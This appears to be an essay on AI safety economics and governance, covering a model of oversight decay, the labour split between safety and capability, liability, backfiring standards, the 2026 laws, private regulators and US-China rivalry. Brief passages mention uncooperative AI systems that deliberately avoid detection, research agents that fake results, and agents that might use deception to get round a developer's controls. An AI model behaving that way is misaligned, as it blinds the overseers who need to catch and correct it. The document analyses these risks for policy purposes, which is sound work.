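AI systems can help with oversight only if they are themselves cooperative. An essay on AI governability by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, models the effects of using AI labour to build new AI. In the model, cooperative labour makes the next systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour makes this harder. Oversight that works well keeps the AI systems that assist with it honest. But if uncooperative labour grows, monitoring deteriorates, more faults go unfixed and the next generation contains still more uncooperative labour, so oversight loses the help it needs to catch up.

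In the model, the share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers is *m*/(*m* + *e*), where *m* is the stock of monitors, audits and fixes, and *e* is the stock of ways misbehaviour can go unnoticed. Some of *e* comes from systems that deliberately avoid detection. The rest builds up as AI systems become more numerous and complex.

In the central case, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative at the start, and monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour. About 6% of what cooperative systems produce is accidentally uncooperative. The uncooperative share rises and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the essay treats as high risk. By the essay's equations, monitoring then covers only about a third of misbehaviour.

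Tripling monitoring effort relative to all AI development keeps the uncooperative share just under 10%, with coverage of about 70%. Fixing known faults faster helps less. Getting the share below 10% this way requires about six times the central rate of fixing, and even an extremely high rate leaves it at about 8%, because developers can't fix faults they haven't found.

In the central case, lowering the uncooperative share at the beginning makes little difference in the long run, because new faults keep appearing and the share drifts back to 25%. A developer that is ahead today will stay ahead only if its monitoring grows with its AI labour.

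When EleutherAI varied the model's uncertain inputs, 35% of the simulated futures ended well. The share was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour contributed as much to AI development as people did, and 29% among the rest. Every good future also had a bad counterpart with almost the same observed misbehaviour, so a low level would be encouraging but would not prove that AI development was safe.

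The essay says that weak evidence supports several of its most important numbers. Its results depend especially heavily on the model's assumption that all of today's misbehaviour can pass itself on to later systems, although most of it can't. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5%, and present spending on monitoring may be sufficient. The model also holds policy fixed, so nobody responds to rising misbehaviour by moving labour from capability to safety. The essay's claim that developers significantly underinvest in safety is therefore much less certain than the feedback it describes.

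### How companies divide AI labour

Even if all these methods work, they help only if companies use them. An AI system that spends a day looking for faults in the next model can't spend that day making it more capable. Suppose a company triples the share of its AI development labour that goes into monitoring, from 5% to 15%. It has 85% left for everything else, while a rival that stays at 5% has 95%, so the rival can put 12% more labour into its next model.

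AI systems are quickly taking on more research work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work. The figures don't measure how much of the research was about safety.

That division could shift without anyone deciding to cut safety. Suppose safety makes up 20% of the work that people lead at a company, but only 5% of the work that AI systems lead, because AI systems do best at tasks with quick, clear results. When AI systems lead 26% of the work, safety makes up 16% of the total. When they lead 90%, it makes up 6.5%, even though it is still 20% of the work that people lead.

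One reply is that a small share of a very large research effort may be enough. If total research has grown tenfold by the time AI systems lead 90% of it, a 6.5% share is more than three times as much safety work as the company did when people led everything. This is reassuring if the number of problems stays fixed, as it might for a list of known faults. But if problems multiply as AI does more work, as they do in EleutherAI's model, the share matters more than the amount.

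AI labour also makes safety research cheaper. In the August experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. However, AI labour makes capability research cheaper too. If the price of both falls by the same proportion, a company still gives up an hour of capability work for each hour of safety work it funds, and the competitive pressure to favour capability work is as strong as before.

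Companies also have a selfish reason to fix some faults in their research agents, because agents that fake results waste computing power. As with products for customers, the incentive is weaker for faults that stay hidden, such as a tendency that does no harm until the systems are much more capable.

Computing power may limit alignment research more than labour does, since alignment experiments still need chips that developers could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. Experiments on small models need far fewer chips, so methods that carry over to larger models, as those in the August experiment did, are especially valuable under competition.

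Putting alignment work first delays capability work less during a pause, when capability work has to wait anyway. When OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, many training and testing jobs remained on hold until the company could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which slowed its progress far less than the same choice would have at full speed.

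## Rules that change the incentive to cut safety

Better oversight tools are of little use if companies have no reason to pay for them. Rules can provide that reason, and different rules address different premises of the argument. Subsidies make safety work cheaper. A standard that binds every competitor keeps careful companies from falling behind. Audits help people find faults, and liability makes companies pay for the ones found. None of these rules changes the first premise, that AI systems take over most economic work.

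### Liability and insurance

Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm its systems did to outsiders, the externality would disappear, and the developer would buy every safety measure that cost less than the harm it prevented. Officials would not have to decide in advance which measures those were.

Liability works for harms that people can trace and companies can afford, such as the chatbot's bad advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, which the economist Steven Shavell (1986) called the judgment proof problem. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and a $2 billion safety measure would cut the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The measure is worth $20 billion to the public. But the company can lose only $100 billion, so the measure saves it just $1 billion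 in expected losses. It will therefore skip the measure even if it expects the courts to be perfectly fair.

Compulsory insurance puts more money at stake. If the same company had to carry $500 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $10 billion without the measure and $5 billion with it. The insurer could offer a $5 billion discount for taking the measure, which is more than the measure costs. However, the insurer has to tell careful developers from careless ones, and it has no record of past catastrophes to learn from. Cover of that size would also use up a large part of the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

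Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each American nuclear reactor operator must buy private insurance and also help pay if another operator's accident costs more than that operator's policy covers. The act caps the operators' total liability at about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because one company's accident threatened them all. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety, but it would not make them pay the full cost of a trillion-dollar disaster.

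In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. If an accident had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming the $2 trillion disaster, the extra damages would be $20 billion, which the company could pay. But a court would have to estimate that chance, and experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of ten or more.

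### How a weak standard can lower safety

A minimum standard applies before any harm happens, so it doesn't depend on what a company can pay afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a penalty of just over one point for haste made care the better choice for both. But a standard that is too low and applies to the wrong company can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of an AI provider and a company that adapts its product.

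The provider first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the application company can then raise it further. In the simplest version, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and customers pay an amount equal to the final level of safety. Suppose the two companies split this revenue equally. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Required safety | Provider adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Application company's profit |
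|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 from the application company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 from the application company | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 from the provider, 1 from the application company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the application company adds 0.25 to the product's safety regardless of how much the provider has added, so any safety the provider leaves out is missing from the final product. Customers pay less for a less safe product, which gives the provider a reason to add safety itself. When the law requires 0.40 from the application company, the provider can add none and still share the revenue from a product with a safety of 0.40. The provider then earns slightly more than it would without the rule, and the product is less safe.

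With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. A lower standard has no effect, and a standard at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard just below the unregulated level will backfire whenever costs take this form and the companies share the revenue.

The bottom row of the table shows a rule that helps everyone. Each company would like to do more safety work if the other did too, but the application company moves last and would break any promise to do more than is in its own interest. The rule makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

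In Tsoy's model, where client firms buy access to a language model, safety standards don't backfire by making the product less safe. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simple cost function and to their not directly modelling competition and bargaining. Bargaining is probably not the main reason, since their model includes a negotiation over revenue and standards backfire under several theories of how that negotiation would go. The response of the company using the provider's model matters more. Tsoy's clients make up whatever safety the provider leaves out even without a standard, so a standard below their target gives the provider no new opportunity to do less, and a standard above it makes the product safer.

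Which paper's model is more realistic depends on whether companies that adapt AI products test until they reach a target or just do as much as they can afford. Neither paper has data on this. A regulator can avoid having to settle the question by setting standards for both the provider and the companies that use its AI model.

Tsoy also compares fines with subsidies. If doubling safety training halves the accident rate, the clients in his model raise their target for training by 41% when fines double the cost of accidents or when a subsidy halves the price of training. Fines reduce the companies' profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies need public money. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. All these results assume perfect enforcement and leave out catastrophes.

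### The laws of 2026

Governments had begun to regulate frontier developers by the end of 2026, but few of their rules set a minimum level of safety.

| Rule | Independent audit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulators can evaluate a model themselves | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
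| New York RAISE Act | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | None |
| White House Accord | Promised by the companies | None |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but the Act still binds it. However, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*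 (2026) in The National Law Review.

Illinois became the third US state to regulate large AI developers' safety practices when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, unlike the California and New York laws, it requires independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, because earlier laws relied mostly on documents that developers wrote about themselves.

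The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer's auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must give the auditor the documents it needs and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

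The audit covers whether a developer has a framework and follows it, but the Act doesn't set how strict the framework must be. A developer can weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI could have kept its clause about rivals. The law makes it harder to break a promise secretly, which helps if developers are in a stag hunt and need to trust one another. It helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains from having weaker promises than its rivals.

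The Act also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal dangerous progress before a model's release. But they are confidential, so they won't directly help rivals check whether a developer is keeping an agreement to slow down.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but most of the categories in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

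The Act's fines are small for a frontier developer. If a six-week delay would cost a company $1.2 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is less than a thousandth of that loss. Bad publicity or a later lawsuit could cost more than the fine, although the Act itself doesn't give victims a right to sue. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue, enough to cancel the gain from skipping the delay if the company expected to be caught.

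New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office to oversee them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have effectively become a national standard because developers sell the same models nationwide. A developer therefore can't easily gain a competitive advantage by moving its headquarters to another state.

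California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how to approve organisations that assess AI risks, and when to withdraw its approval. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has some reason to pay for an audit.

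Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, described the signed version as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as existing law. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

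The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so a company that would gain by cutting safety work still gains after signing.

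### Private regulators

AI changes faster than legislators can pass laws, so many governments leave the technical details of regulation to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, object that voters then have no say in decisions about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster innovation.

Under one proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private companies that can show they know how to achieve it. Every carmaker must then hire one of these private regulators, which can inspect and penalise it. The regulators compete for customers, so they have a reason to develop cheaper and better methods. A bank's regulator, for example, might build an AI system that constantly samples the bank's transactions. The government audits the regulators and can revoke their licences.

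The proposal targets two reasons companies cut safety, because better methods make safety work cheaper and faults easier to catch. Private regulators could also work in several countries, which would make it harder for companies to escape the rules by moving. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could switch agencies if they disliked the ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. Illinois forbids paying an auditor according to its findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year.

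Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That is feasible for fraud or car crashes, which happen often enough to measure, but much harder for catastrophes. A lax regulator that allowed a 2% chance of catastrophe each year would still have an 82% chance of a perfect record after ten years, compared with 99% for a regulator that kept the annual chance to 0.1%. To tell the two apart, the government would have to judge their methods, which requires some of the expertise it was trying to buy.

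### Fewer competitors and joint agreements

Governments could also reduce the competition itself. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers makes them spend more of it on speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

A merger between developers would end the competition between them, but the merged company could charge customers more and would face fewer rivals able to expose its mistakes. If powerful AI can help a small group take over a government, as Davidson fears, concentrating it in one company would also make a takeover easier.

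An agreement to slow down would keep the companies separate, but it might break competition law. Agreements to share safety research are usually easy to defend, but an agreement to delay products looks much more like a cartel restricting supply, and American courts don't readily accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court ruled against the association because competition law doesn't allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful.

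Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement to settle on a low common standard, or to keep prices high during a pause.

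A law that required all developers to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Without such a law, companies can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint plan, but a favorable answer doesn't stop customers or rivals from suing.

### What regulation can cost

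David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some merit, because fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. A rule that costs $10 million a year to follow takes 0.02% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10% at one that brings in $100 million. Illinois reduces this problem by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. However, this means that a company with a dangerous model and $400 million in revenue doesn't need an audit.

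Delay also deprives the public of a model's benefits. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 billion a year to its users, through things like better medicine and cheaper services. A rule that holds it back for six weeks costs them about $11.5 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by more than about 0.6 percentage points. People who think the risk is tiny will therefore reasonably oppose a rule that others strongly support. But if a catastrophe could kill everyone, the loss can't be measured in money, and a much smaller reduction in risk could justify the delay.

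Rules can also lock in the wrong measure of safety. Illinois and the EU both identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, and some will fall below the threshold. A law requiring developers to monitor their models' written reasoning would have looked sensible in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing its reasoning down. Illinois avoids fixing a method by letting each developer write its own framework, but then the law can't guarantee that the frameworks are strict.

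### Rivalry between states

A national rule can stop domestic companies from undercutting one another, but it doesn't bind foreign ones. Opponents of regulation in the United States argue that restraint would let China take the lead. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. OpenAI told the US government the same year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Congress did not pass, also cited the race with China.

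Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and challenges three assumptions behind it.

A country that gains a lead by dropping safety rules may not keep it. Abiri points out that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, the benefit of deregulation is brief, while the dangerous capabilities it encourages spread to everyone.

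The same figures also support his opponents' case, because a small lead is easy to lose. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, even a lead of a few months might grow into a lasting one. However, slowing down doesn't necessarily mean losing the whole lead. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower that relies on copying catches up more slowly once the leader halts.

Abiri also disputes the assumption that safety rules slow companies down. He argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and he cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The review is good evidence that not every rule cripples an industry, but it is weaker evidence about rules meant to delay the most capable models, because environmental rules, such as those requiring filters on chimneys, rarely stop a factory from launching its next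 product.

The final assumption is that being ahead makes a country safer. Abiri argues that deregulation would instead make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, give more groups access to biological weapons later, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems they can't control. His argument is strongest for accidents and misuse, which threaten a country whether or not it is ahead. It is less persuasive to a government that fears a rival's military use of AI more than its own mistakes. That government would face something like a prisoner's dilemma even if it accepted that the race was dangerous.

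Since 2023, China has required companies to register many public AI services and assess their security, so the claim that it will race without restraint is too simple. These rules are more about controlling content than preventing catastrophe, but a government that already supervises its AI companies closely could enforce an agreement on them if it wanted one.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Axios covered the announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Days later, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

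An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is training new models, which both would need to know before relying on a joint slowdown.
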